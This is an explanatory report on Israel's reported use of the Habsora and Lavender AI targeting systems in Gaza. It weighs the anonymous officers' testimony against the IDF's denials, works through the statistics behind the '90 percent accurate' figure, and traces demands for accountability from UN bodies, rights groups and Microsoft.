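# Calls for accountability over Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

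## What are Habsora and Lavender, and what was reported about their use?

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded with an air campaign and, from late October, a ground invasion. The death toll in Gaza had passed 72,000 by February 2026, according to Health Ministry figures cited in Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an essay strongly critical of the war.

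The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military, used software to help find targets for its campaign in Gaza, and two systems have drawn most of the attention. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", combines intelligence data and suggests buildings and other objects to strike. Lavender reportedly scores Gaza's residents by how likely each is to belong to an armed group, though the IDF calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Most of what the public knows about their wartime use comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in November 2023 and April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call.

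Habsora and Lavender are decision-support systems, software that gives information or recommendations to people who decide whom or what to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch, which published a technical analysis of the IDF's digital tools in 2024, puts both systems outside that category because a person still makes each decision to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) also classifies both as decision-support systems.

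The dispute over Habsora and Lavender concerns three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only the military targets. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Soldiers call that expected harm collateral damage, and the IDF's Hebrew acronym for it is NAZA.

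### Habsora and the supply of targets

The IDF began the war short of targets. According to a Yedioth Ahronoth account retold by Ben Daniel, Herzi Halevi, then head of the IDF, told ministers about 48 hours into the war that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. Intelligence officers recalled that in earlier wars, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets of military value within three weeks in 2014 and within ten days in 2021.

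*‘A mass assassination factory’*, the first of the two investigations, appeared in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2023. Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community and asked why the army still had things to bomb after nearly two months. One reason was Habsora, which the IDF's spokesperson had said on 2 November used automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace". The other was policy, as the sources described looser limits on civilian deaths and a wider choice of what to hit.

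The investigation also gave the number of targets struck in each major operation in Gaza since 2008, from which daily rates follow.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | about 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | about 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | about 429 |

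The 2023 rate is roughly three and a half to four times that of 2014. It is a little more than double the 2012 rate, but the 2012 operation lasted eight days, while the IDF kept up the 2023 pace for five weeks. Habsora could help explain the increase, but the table does not measure its contribution, because nobody has published what share of the 15,000 came from it.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet earlier in 2023 that the IDF had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 a day in the May 2021 operation. That is 730 times the rate, but it compares a slow peacetime year with a wartime peak. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, gave a smaller estimate in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He said that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Habsora and its associated systems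 might produce around 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times the rate. The Jerusalem Post quoted an officer of Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, who also spoke of 200 new targets over ten days in 2021. The public figures for the 2021 operation therefore differ by a factor of about five, perhaps because the speakers were counting different kinds of target.

What counted as a target matters as much as how many there were. The sources sorted what Israeli aircraft struck into four categories:

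- tactical targets, such as armed cells, rocket launchers, weapons stores and headquarters;
- underground targets, mainly tunnels, some of them beneath homes;
- "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices;
- the family homes of suspected Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives.

Power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days, according to the IDF. Officers who had worked on such strikes in the past said that the army could nearly always find some Hamas connection in a tower, and that the real aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch later listed these categories as what Habsora identifies, but the original report used them to classify everything struck from the air. Its sources expressly tied only family homes to Habsora.

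Five sources said that each target file included the number of civilians a strike on a home would probably kill. Commanders then set a limit on these expected deaths for everyone. Under a directive of "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. A person still looked at each target before the attack, but one former officer said they did not need to spend long on it. Another, who had worked in the targets division the army set up in 2019, said that staff worked from a checklist and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

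### Lavender and the list of people

The second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared on 3 April 2024 and drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They said the army changed its targeting policy before any change in software. In earlier wars, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could bomb at home even with civilians present. For each commander, an officer had to cross-check the evidence, find the address and establish when the person was there. After 7 October, the army applied the term to every operative in Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior operatives and did not know who most of them were.

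At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. For about the first two weeks of the war, the army used the system's lists only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of them, and received approval to adopt the lists wholesale. From then on, the sources said, officers did not have to ask why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. The IDF denies this and says that an analyst must independently examine every target.

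According to the officers, the only remaining check on junior suspects was that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just long enough to hear whether a voice on the phone was male. This could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not what B. described as the most common error, in which a Hamas member gave a phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the air force bombed the new owner at home.

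Officers used other tools to time the strikes. One of them, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted an operator when a marked person entered a chosen location, usually the family house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not establish anything else about how it works. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track. One told Abraham about adding some 1,200 people in a day, without orders, because the number of attacks had dropped. The strikes usually came at night. Against junior suspects, the army used unguided bombs, which bring down a whole building, to save its more expensive precision weapons.

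In a strike on a junior operative, officers could kill up to a fixed number of civilians without weighing the individual case. One source put the limit at 15 and another at 20. The limit also changed over time. B. remembered it as 15 in the first week, then five, which made it hard to bomb a house with the whole family inside, before it rose again. When the target was a battalion or brigade commander, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. These figures are the maximum deaths allowed, not the average number of people killed in a strike.

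According to UN figures that Abraham cites, more than half of the people killed in the first month of the war, 6,120 people, came from just 1,340 families. This is consistent with a practice of bombing houses with the occupants inside, though it doesn't show how many of those houses were on the list because of Lavender.

Some of the officers did not regret what they described. One argued that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant, and that the army had to accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

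All of the sources are anonymous. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that Fortune could not verify their accounts, which +972 had shared with the Guardian. The Guardian's April 2024 Lavender story, reposted by Ednews, contains the same remarks about 20 seconds and grieving soldiers, so it does not add a second set of witnesses. The reporting on Habsora is better corroborated, because the Guardian's separate report on that system, excerpted by OODA Loop, used the newspaper's own interviews with intelligence sources. The Washington Post has also done its own reporting on the IDF's AI tools, according to Ynetnews. The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, features 24 soldiers, but some of their testimony had already been used in the earlier investigations, according to +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026). Counting the articles would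 therefore overestimate how many people have spoken.

### How a system of this kind scores people

Human Rights Watch identified the probable method as positive-unlabelled learning, a form of machine learning for cases in which the user has confirmed examples of one class and none of the other. Applied to Gaza, it would run roughly like this:

1. Analysts supply a list of people whom Israeli intelligence already regards as members of an armed group. These are the positive examples.
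2. Everyone else goes in without a label. Most are civilians and some are members whom nobody has yet found, and the algorithm has no way of knowing in advance which are which.
3. The algorithm searches the surveillance data for features that are common among the known members and rarer in the rest of the population.
4. It gives each person a score for how closely they match. In Lavender's case, Abraham's sources said, the scale ran from 1 to 100 and covered almost everyone in Gaza.
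5. People choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

In the last step, people set the threshold for adding someone to the target list, and by the officers' account they changed it according to the demand for targets. B. told Abraham that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. A lower threshold adds names without adding any intelligence about anyone on the list, and the new names are by construction the people who least resemble known members. B. said that at such times the system began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers.

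Mistakes can also come from the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. An algorithm trained on such examples will flag more people who communicate the way rescue workers do. And since the training data includes no confirmed civilians, it can't be used to measure how often the system marks one. That requires checking a sample by hand, which is why the test on several hundred names was so important.

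The evidence for this method comes mainly from a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom the press could name only as Colonel Yoav. The Jerusalem Post reported that Yoav outlined a process that went from an original group to its close circle of personal connections, then to relevant features, a ranking and thresholds, with feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported that the input was a list of previously incriminated people and that the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. Ynetnews reported that the IDF had used the system in May 2021 to identify leaders of Hamas rocket units.

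Human Rights Watch infers from the resemblance that the tool in the talk was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (Woodcock and Rehak 2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, they describe positive-unlabelled learning, without qualification, as the way Lavender works. Human Rights Watch says only that Habsora probably uses the same method.

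The idea was published before the war, in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021) by "Brigadier General Y.S." Sources in Unit 8200 confirmed to Abraham that Y.S. was their commander, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. Sariel complained that people were a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He outlined a "target machine" that would draw on hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and changing address frequently. Sariel and Yoav both insisted that people would make the final decision.

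It is not known whether Lavender uses those features. If it does, the war will have made them less reliable. By late November 2023, according to UN figures, 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes, so regularly changing address or borrowing a phone no longer set anyone apart.

### What "90 percent accurate" means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, that is about 3,700 people. The 10 percent figure comes from a sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Suppose the staff checked 300 names (the report gives no exact number, only "several hundred") and found 30 of them wrong. The standard error is then √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 6.6 to 13.4 percent. Across 37,000 names, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people, counting only sampling error.

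The 90 percent must describe the names the system selected, meaning that nine in ten of the people it marked were, in the checkers' judgment, affiliated with Hamas. Statisticians call this measure precision, and it does not show how many Hamas members the system missed. The figure cannot be the share of all people in Gaza whom the system classified correctly. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, half of them children according to MERIP, which leaves about 1.15 million adults. A system that was wrong about one adult in ten would make 115,000 mistakes. Israel estimated that there were about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, so at most 30,000 of those mistakes could be members the system had missed. The other 85,000 or more would be civilians on the list, over twice as many people as the list ever reportedly held.

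Even read this way, the figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the list. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than Israel's estimate of 30,000 for Hamas's whole membership. Islamic Jihad's fighters, whom Lavender was also meant to mark, may account for the difference, and Israel's estimate was a round number. But the hand check took place about two weeks into the war, at whatever threshold then applied, while 37,000 was the peak of a total that changed with the threshold. If the threshold was looser at the peak, the share of errors was probably above 10 percent, and 3,700 is too low. The result also depends on what the checkers accepted as affiliation. One source asked whether somebody who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative, and called the boundary vague.

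The 3,700 figure is also not an estimate of deaths. The IDF did not strike everyone on the list, and the 10 percent does not include relatives and neighbours who died alongside correctly identified militants.

Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Mimran estimated that under the older way of working, 20 officers needed 300 days to produce 50 to 100 targets, or 60 to 120 officer-days per target. The two tasks differ because the older figure includes finding the target as well as checking it. B., who did dozens of the short reviews every day, claimed to have added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

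## How has the Israeli military answered, and what has later evidence added?

The IDF was at first open about Habsora's speed, saying in November 2023 that the system used automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace". In April 2024 it still did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, as Opinio Juris noted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). After the Lavender report, it emphasized the people who work with the software.

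In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that both an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target.

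### The approval chain

The IDF published its fullest account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It describes the following procedure:

1. An intelligence analyst identifies the target. The Intelligence Directorate's standing procedure reserves this step for a trained and authorised person. The target must be a military object, a member of an organised armed group or someone taking a direct part in the fighting.
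2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's finding.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists and considering operational, policy, humanitarian and legal factors. The officers who identify targets do not make this decision.
4. Before the attack, the forces take feasible precautions and assess proportionality for that particular strike. The procedures do not allow them to approve strikes by category.

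An unnamed military official gave i24NEWS a longer account of the targeting process in *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official described seven stages: analysis, verification by a second intelligence officer, planning, legal review, the commander's decision, a last check before the strike, and a review afterwards by a separate unit. In this account, the commander weighs civilian harm when approving the strike.

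Only the first two stages are mainly about identifying the target. After that, planners choose the weapon and the timing, and lawyers and commanders judge the strike on the intelligence they receive. If the analyst and the second officer both accept a wrong identification, the later stages could limit the harm from the strike but still approve the wrong target. Surveillance just before the strike might reveal the mistake, but the number of stages alone is weak evidence of how well the IDF checked Lavender's output.

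In the June 2024 statement, the IDF said that Habsora combines separate datasets and suggests that an analyst examine physical objects more likely to be linked to an armed group. It said the analyst must check the basis for each suggestion and cannot rely on it alone. The IDF described Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects information about operatives. The military said it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that being listed there cannot be the sole ground for treating someone as a target.

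### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | Officers who spoke to Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Does Habsora suggest targets? | Yes | It suggests objects for an analyst to research |
| Does Lavender rate people? | Yes, from 1 to 100 | It uses no AI that predicts who is a terrorist |
| Could a listing be enough for a strike? | Yes, for junior suspects, once someone had checked that the target was a man | No, that would breach protocol |
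| How long did a review take? | About 20 seconds | No figure |
| How often was the list wrong? | About 10 percent of a sample | No figure, but the tools reduce errors |
| Was there a fixed limit on civilian deaths? | Yes, between 5 and 20 for a junior operative | No, commanders assessed each strike |
| Did commanders accept more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander? | Yes, several times | No |

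The remaining dispute over Habsora is mostly about wording. If software picks out a building as possibly military for an analyst who is looking for targets, that building is a suggested target in any ordinary sense. The IDF most often denies that software selects targets on its own, but this does not contradict Abraham's sources, who described people approving every attack. Some coverage went further than the evidence. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that Lavender's lists had reportedly led to around 37,000 deaths, but 37,000 was the number of people marked.

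Accounts of whether Lavender rates people directly contradict each other, and the IDF's earlier words count against its denial. In the February 2023 talk, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool of this kind, which the IDF had used in 2021. The April 2024 denial could still be accurate if the army had since dropped that tool, or if by "identifies" the IDF meant a person's final decision. But the IDF did not repeat its denial about prediction in the June 2024 statement, even in the October 2026 version. It denied only that the systems choose targets independently or provide the sole basis for a strike. A database used to cross-reference intelligence can also hold a score for each person.

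The IDF's denial that Lavender is a list of targets is also narrow. It covers only "confirmed" operatives, so Lavender could still be a list of suspects whom someone has to confirm. UPI pointed out that because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, a database of purported members is in effect a list of potential targets. The IDF similarly told the Guardian that anyone identified as a member of an armed group is a lawful target.

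That makes the quality of the confirmation decisive, and the most useful later evidence on it came from the New York Times. Its investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, published on 26 December 2024, drew on interviews with more than a hundred people. Three officers told the newspaper that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant simply because he was listed on Lavender. The IDF (2025) replied a month later that it was unaware of such cases, that they would breach its protocols and that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. It also objected that it could not assess the credibility of unidentified sources.

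This is weaker than a denial that the practice occurred. The written rule and the practice the officers described could both be real if some units ignored the rule under pressure. Three officers' accounts cannot show how common the practice was, and the IDF noted that the newspaper had not presented it as a general trend. It is also not known whether any of the three had spoken to Abraham.

The IDF has given no figure in response to the claim about 20-second reviews. It says analysts must conduct an independent examination and, for Habsora, explore each suggestion thoroughly. On errors, it says the tools make analysis more precise, but it has published no measurements. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but found no indication of a process for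 correcting the model while it was in use. The IDF says it updates the records in a database, but this would not by itself fix a model that had learned the wrong pattern.

Reports of fixed limits on civilian deaths may partly reflect a misunderstanding. The IDF told the New York Times that its regulations can require approval from higher command when expected civilian harm passes certain thresholds. By this account, a figure such as 20 determined who could approve a strike, and that person still had to judge whether the strike was proportionate. An officer could easily have remembered the figure as the number of deaths allowed. But if commanders approved nearly every strike below the threshold, it would have worked as an allowance in practice. The IDF has not published how often they refused.

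The IDF's denial about larger numbers of civilian casualties has become more qualified. In April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), a spokesman wrote that the IDF had not targeted any individual Hamas member in a strike expected to cause 100 civilian casualties. In January 2025 the IDF said that it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. The newer wording does not cover a strike with a second military purpose. The IDF acknowledged attacking senior figures who were with other militants in important military infrastructure, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. The two sides may be describing the same events if Abraham's sources meant those strikes, but otherwise one side is wrong.

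The IDF made its clearest concession about wartime practice in the same reply. The New York Times had written that officers often lacked the time or resources for certain ways of estimating civilian casualties. The IDF agreed that this was true in "certain phases of the conflict", saying such measures were not feasible then, but denied breaking the law. It called the criticism "partial and flawed" but did not deny that officers had at times used a neighbourhood's general evacuation rate to estimate how many people were still there. Such an estimate can be badly wrong for a single house. If 80 percent of a neighbourhood has left, applying that rate to a building that normally holds 20 people gives an estimate of four. If nobody in that building has left, the true number is 20, or more if relatives have moved in.

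In its statements of April 2024, June 2024 and January 2025, the IDF left several questions unanswered:

- whether Lavender gives people a score, and what score leads to further action;
- how much time analysts spent on each target, or had to spend;
- what error rate the IDF measured before or after adopting the lists;
- how many of Habsora's suggestions analysts rejected;
- what Where's Daddy? does, since none of the three statements mentions it.

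Human Rights Watch reported in *Gaza* (2024) that it had not been possible to document when and where the IDF used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### The film NAZA

Abraham and Szor's documentary opened at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. The directors had interviewed the 24 soldiers over three years, mostly at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers, who agreed to speak only if the directors concealed their identities. +972 Magazine published the directors' account of the work on the day of the premiere.

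In the film, officers described an AI-assisted system that identified targets with data from thousands of hacked mobile phones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, which drew on Reuters. They said that hearing "daddy's home" over a child's phone was sufficient grounds for a strike. This resembles the reported purpose of Where's Daddy?, but the cue is something a family member says. That cue would be unreliable without other confirmation, since a child can be wrong or mean another man. The directors write that in many cases the target was not in the house.

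The casualty figures are also higher than in the earlier reports. Abraham told Reuters that expected civilian deaths could sometimes reach 500. One interviewee, quoted by The National (2026), said that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", which could mean either a permitted number of deaths or a threshold for seeking approval.

There is dispute over how well the directors checked all this. The website for Abraham and Szor's film, *נז״א*, has a section on fact-checking and links to the Local Call investigations on which they based the film. It also lists reporting by Haaretz, the New York Times, the Associated Press, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, which described Israel's system as an "AI factory" in a December 2024 investigation. Such reporting can support a claim about general policy, but it cannot confirm what one interviewee says about one night's work.

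Israeli critics focused on that weakness. *הטענות של הסרט "נז"א" נגד צה"ל חמורות. כך גם הכשלים העיתונאיים שלו* (Fabian, 2026) called the allegations grave but faulted the film for dubious sourcing, missing context and a lack of investigative rigour. The Walla opinion piece *יש עדויות, אין תחקיר* called the testimonies disturbing but criticised the film for lacking basic details and not engaging with the army's version.

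The IDF rejected the film on 11 September 2026, saying that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the army. It gave a detailed response on 1 October, which Ben Kimon (2026) reported point by point in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The IDF said that AI had never independently selected targets and that IDF directives had never automatically authorised strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians. It also said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number".

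The IDF also argued that the interviewees saw only the beginning of the process. An analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and never learn that planners later chose a smaller weapon, changed the timing or received new evacuation data. This is a fair objection to testimony about expected deaths, particularly the figure of 500. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the IDF added that the film gives no specific targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. Without these details, nobody outside the army can compare an analyst's first estimate with the actual number of deaths.

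The objection is weaker against what the interviewees say about identifying targets, because they worked at that stage. It also depends on all of them having worked there. The military official told i24NEWS that they had, but Abraham and Szor say that the 24 came from both intelligence and fire operations, and they quote an officer who personally gave clearance to bomb. The IDF also said in September that it could not tell whether these people had served, yet two weeks later the official said at which stage they had all served.

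Neither side has seen all of the other's evidence. The IDF based its response on press coverage, the directors' public statements and the account of a representative who attended a screening. It says the directors did not put the allegations to it before publication and declined to give it a copy of the film, which is now free to watch online. Witnesses who might add the missing details have reason to stay anonymous. Arutz Sheva's *נתניהו דורש* (2026) reports that on 11 October Prime Minister Netanyahu asked the attorney general and the heads of the army and the Shin Bet security service to investigate the film's participants and put them on trial.

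### Software or policy?

If the officers' account is right, misidentification, the focus of public debate, probably caused a minority of the civilian deaths in strikes on people Lavender marked. Suppose the air force bombs the homes of 100 people on the list, 10 of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills the marked person and five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians: the 10 wrongly marked people and 500 bystanders. With a perfect list, the air force would have spared 10 homes and 60 civilians. The other 450 civilians, or 88 percent, would still have died because they were near someone the list identified correctly. If each strike kills only one bystander, a perfect list prevents 20 of 110 civilian deaths. These bystander numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published the real average, but better accuracy prevents only a small share of civilian deaths when commanders accept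 several bystander deaths for each junior militant.

The software probably contributed mainly by increasing the number of strikes. That effect multiplies with the effect of policy, so there is no single correct way to divide the deaths between them. For example, if software made four times as many strikes possible and looser limits doubled the deaths in each, total deaths would rise eightfold. Removing the software would then prevent three quarters of those deaths and restoring the old limits would prevent half, which adds up to 125 percent.

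Overall casualty figures cannot separate the causes either. Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 73,000 Palestinian deaths by September 2026, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified IDF database of militants, and Local Call's headline put civilians at 83 percent of the dead. The IDF disputes the figure. Such a count overstates the civilian share by including any fighters whom Israeli intelligence had not identified, and understates it by leaving out any civilians whom the army wrongly recorded as militants. It also covers everyone killed in the war, including people who died in ground fighting or in strikes that did not involve Habsora or Lavender.

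The IDF argues that the destruction is so extensive because this war, unlike earlier operations with limited aims, was meant to dismantle Hamas completely, and because Hamas had spent 16 years building its forces into civilian areas. "When the same rules are applied to different realities, they yield different outcomes", it wrote in January 2025. These differences could explain many more strikes, and many more deaths in strikes on tunnels beneath homes, but not why an army would wait for a junior militant to go home to his family before bombing him. The IDF told the Guardian that it rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, but it did not say whether it preferred to strike suspects there.

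If the officers are right, people made the most important choices, which were to extend the target list to every operative, lower the threshold when names ran out, shorten the review and accept more civilian deaths. The IDF said in April 2024 that its legal policy on who may be attacked had not changed during the war. That is compatible with the officers' account, because the army may always have regarded junior members as lawful targets without bombing them at home. Lavender then made the broader policy practical, since at the older pace that Mimran described, the army could hardly have listed 37,000 people in the first months of the war without software.

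Abraham and Szor also present the civilian deaths as the result of policy and orders. They cite an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which he could hear a family going about its evening before he cleared the strike. The IDF objects that the directors treat its casualty estimates as proof of indifference when the law requires such estimates. On either reading, the army expected civilians to die in many of these strikes and had estimated how many, so a computer's mistake about who was in the house cannot explain those deaths.

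## Who demanded accountability, and what came of it?

UN bodies, rights groups and scholars began to demand action within days of the Lavender investigation. They called for an investigation of the systems, disclosure of how the IDF used them, a halt or limits to their use, and repair of the harm. By late 2026, the clearest result was Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, though the reason it gave was mass surveillance, not targeting. No official investigation of Habsora or Lavender is publicly known.

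### The first demands, April 2024

On 4 April 2024, the day after the Lavender investigation appeared, the White House spokesman John Kirby told CNN that the United States was looking into it. No findings from that review are public.

The next day, in *Secretary-General's press encounter on Gaza*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2024) said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel used AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas. He objected to leaving any part of a life-and-death decision to "the cold calculation of algorithms" and warned that such uses blur accountability, but he made no specific request of Israel about AI. He called for independent investigations later in his remarks, after turning to the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers that week.

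The same day, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on the war, *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024), by 28 votes to 6 with 13 abstentions. The United States and Germany voted against. The Council condemned "the use of artificial intelligence to aid military decision-making that may contribute" to international crimes, but did not name a system, cite evidence or request any action in that clause.

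The Council's requests were broader. It called on all states to stop selling arms to Israel, and to withhold surveillance technology if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone might use it to violate human rights. It also demanded that Israel let in the Commission of Inquiry, the Council's investigative body on Israel and the Palestinian territories. Israel's ambassador called the resolution "a stain" on the Council and the UN, according to the news report *UN rights council demands halt to arms sales to Israel*.

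Marc Owen Jones, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, called for a moratorium on the use of AI in the war. Jones treated the reports as fact and spoke of an "AI-assisted genocide".

Five UN special rapporteurs were more careful about the AI reports in a joint statement of 15 April, published by the United Nations. They included Balakrishnan Rajagopal (housing) and Francesca Albanese (the occupied Palestinian territory). Special rapporteurs report to the Human Rights Council, but they are not UN staff and serve in their individual capacity, so they do not speak for the UN as a whole.

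The five wrote that, "if proven true", the use of Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, combined with less human care to avoid civilian harm, would help explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. They attached this condition only to the AI reports, not to their accusation of crimes against humanity by Israel over the destruction of housing.

The experts also said that more than 15,000 people, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", had died in the first six weeks, when the IDF seemed to have relied largely on AI to select targets. That is about 357 deaths a day, compared with about 121 a day for the remaining 18,000 or so deaths up to mid-April. But the air campaign was also most intense in those six weeks, so the timing does not show what the software contributed. According to the officers, the army did not adopt Lavender's lists wholesale until about two weeks into the war.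 The experts seem to have counted everyone killed as a civilian, since 15,000 is "almost half" of the total death toll of 33,000.

Their main demand was a "reparative approach" to rebuilding Gaza, starting with Israel and the countries that had given it military, material or political support. They based this demand on the overall destruction, including damage to 60 to 70 percent of Gaza's homes, so it does not depend on the reports about AI being true.

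### Later demands on Israel and its suppliers

Human Rights Watch made the most direct request for an investigation of the tools themselves. It sent the IDF a letter with detailed questions on 13 May 2024, and reported that it had received no reply by 10 September, although the IDF had published its general account of the systems in June. It then called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to deaths and destruction, and how to prevent further harm, but did not say who should carry them out. It also urged the IDF never to base a targeting decision solely on a machine-learning recommendation, which the IDF says its rules already forbid.

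The *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024) followed ten days later. The UN committee, whose members are Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka, asked Israel to review its military procedures immediately, to make sure that soldiers were not in effect under orders to violate human rights, and to let in international fact-finding missions. It asked other states to hold companies accountable for supplying AI or algorithmic decision systems that enabled Israel's campaign.

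The committee's account of the targeting systems cited seven news articles, three of them from +972 Magazine, and the special rapporteurs' statement, which was made in response to the reporting. The account gave the claims official weight but added no independent evidence. The report used words such as "reportedly" and "purportedly", but in a United Nations (2024) press release of 14 November, the committee stated without qualification that Israel used AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight". Five days later, Israel's delegate told a General Assembly committee that the report distorted reality, according to a United Nations (2024) meeting summary.

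In her 2025 report to the Human Rights Council, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, Albanese named dozens of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and the data company Palantir. She urged companies to end business that contributed to violations and asked the International Criminal Court (ICC) and national courts to investigate executives. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on her, citing her efforts to prompt ICC action against American and Israeli officials and companies. Palantir has said that the Israeli targeting systems are independent of its technology and predate its 2024 partnership with Israel's defence ministry, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

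Rights groups made their most specific requests to Microsoft. On 26 September 2025, a day after Microsoft announced the cut-off, Human Rights Watch and five partner organisations asked the company to re-examine all its Israeli government contracts and suspend any service that contributed to abuses (*Israel/Palestine*, 2025). In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF, with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its inquiry.

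| Date | Demand | Kind | Addressed to | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Moratorium on AI in the war (Jones) | Restrict | No named body | None known |
| 5 April 2024 | Access for the Commission of Inquiry (UN Human Rights Council) | Investigate | Israel | No cooperation, as of the commission's June 2024 report |
| 5 April 2024 | Halt to arms sales and limits on surveillance exports (UN Human Rights Council) | Restrict | All states | Not binding; no limit tied to the AI systems is known |
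| 15 April 2024 | Reparative rebuilding (five special rapporteurs) | Repair | Israel and its backers | No reparations tied to the systems are known |
| 13 May 2024 | Answers to detailed questions (Human Rights Watch) | Disclose | IDF | No reply by September 2024 |
| 10 September 2024 | Impartial investigations of the tools (Human Rights Watch) | Investigate | No named body | None known |
| 20 September 2024 | Review of military procedures (UN Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices) | Investigate | Israel | None known |
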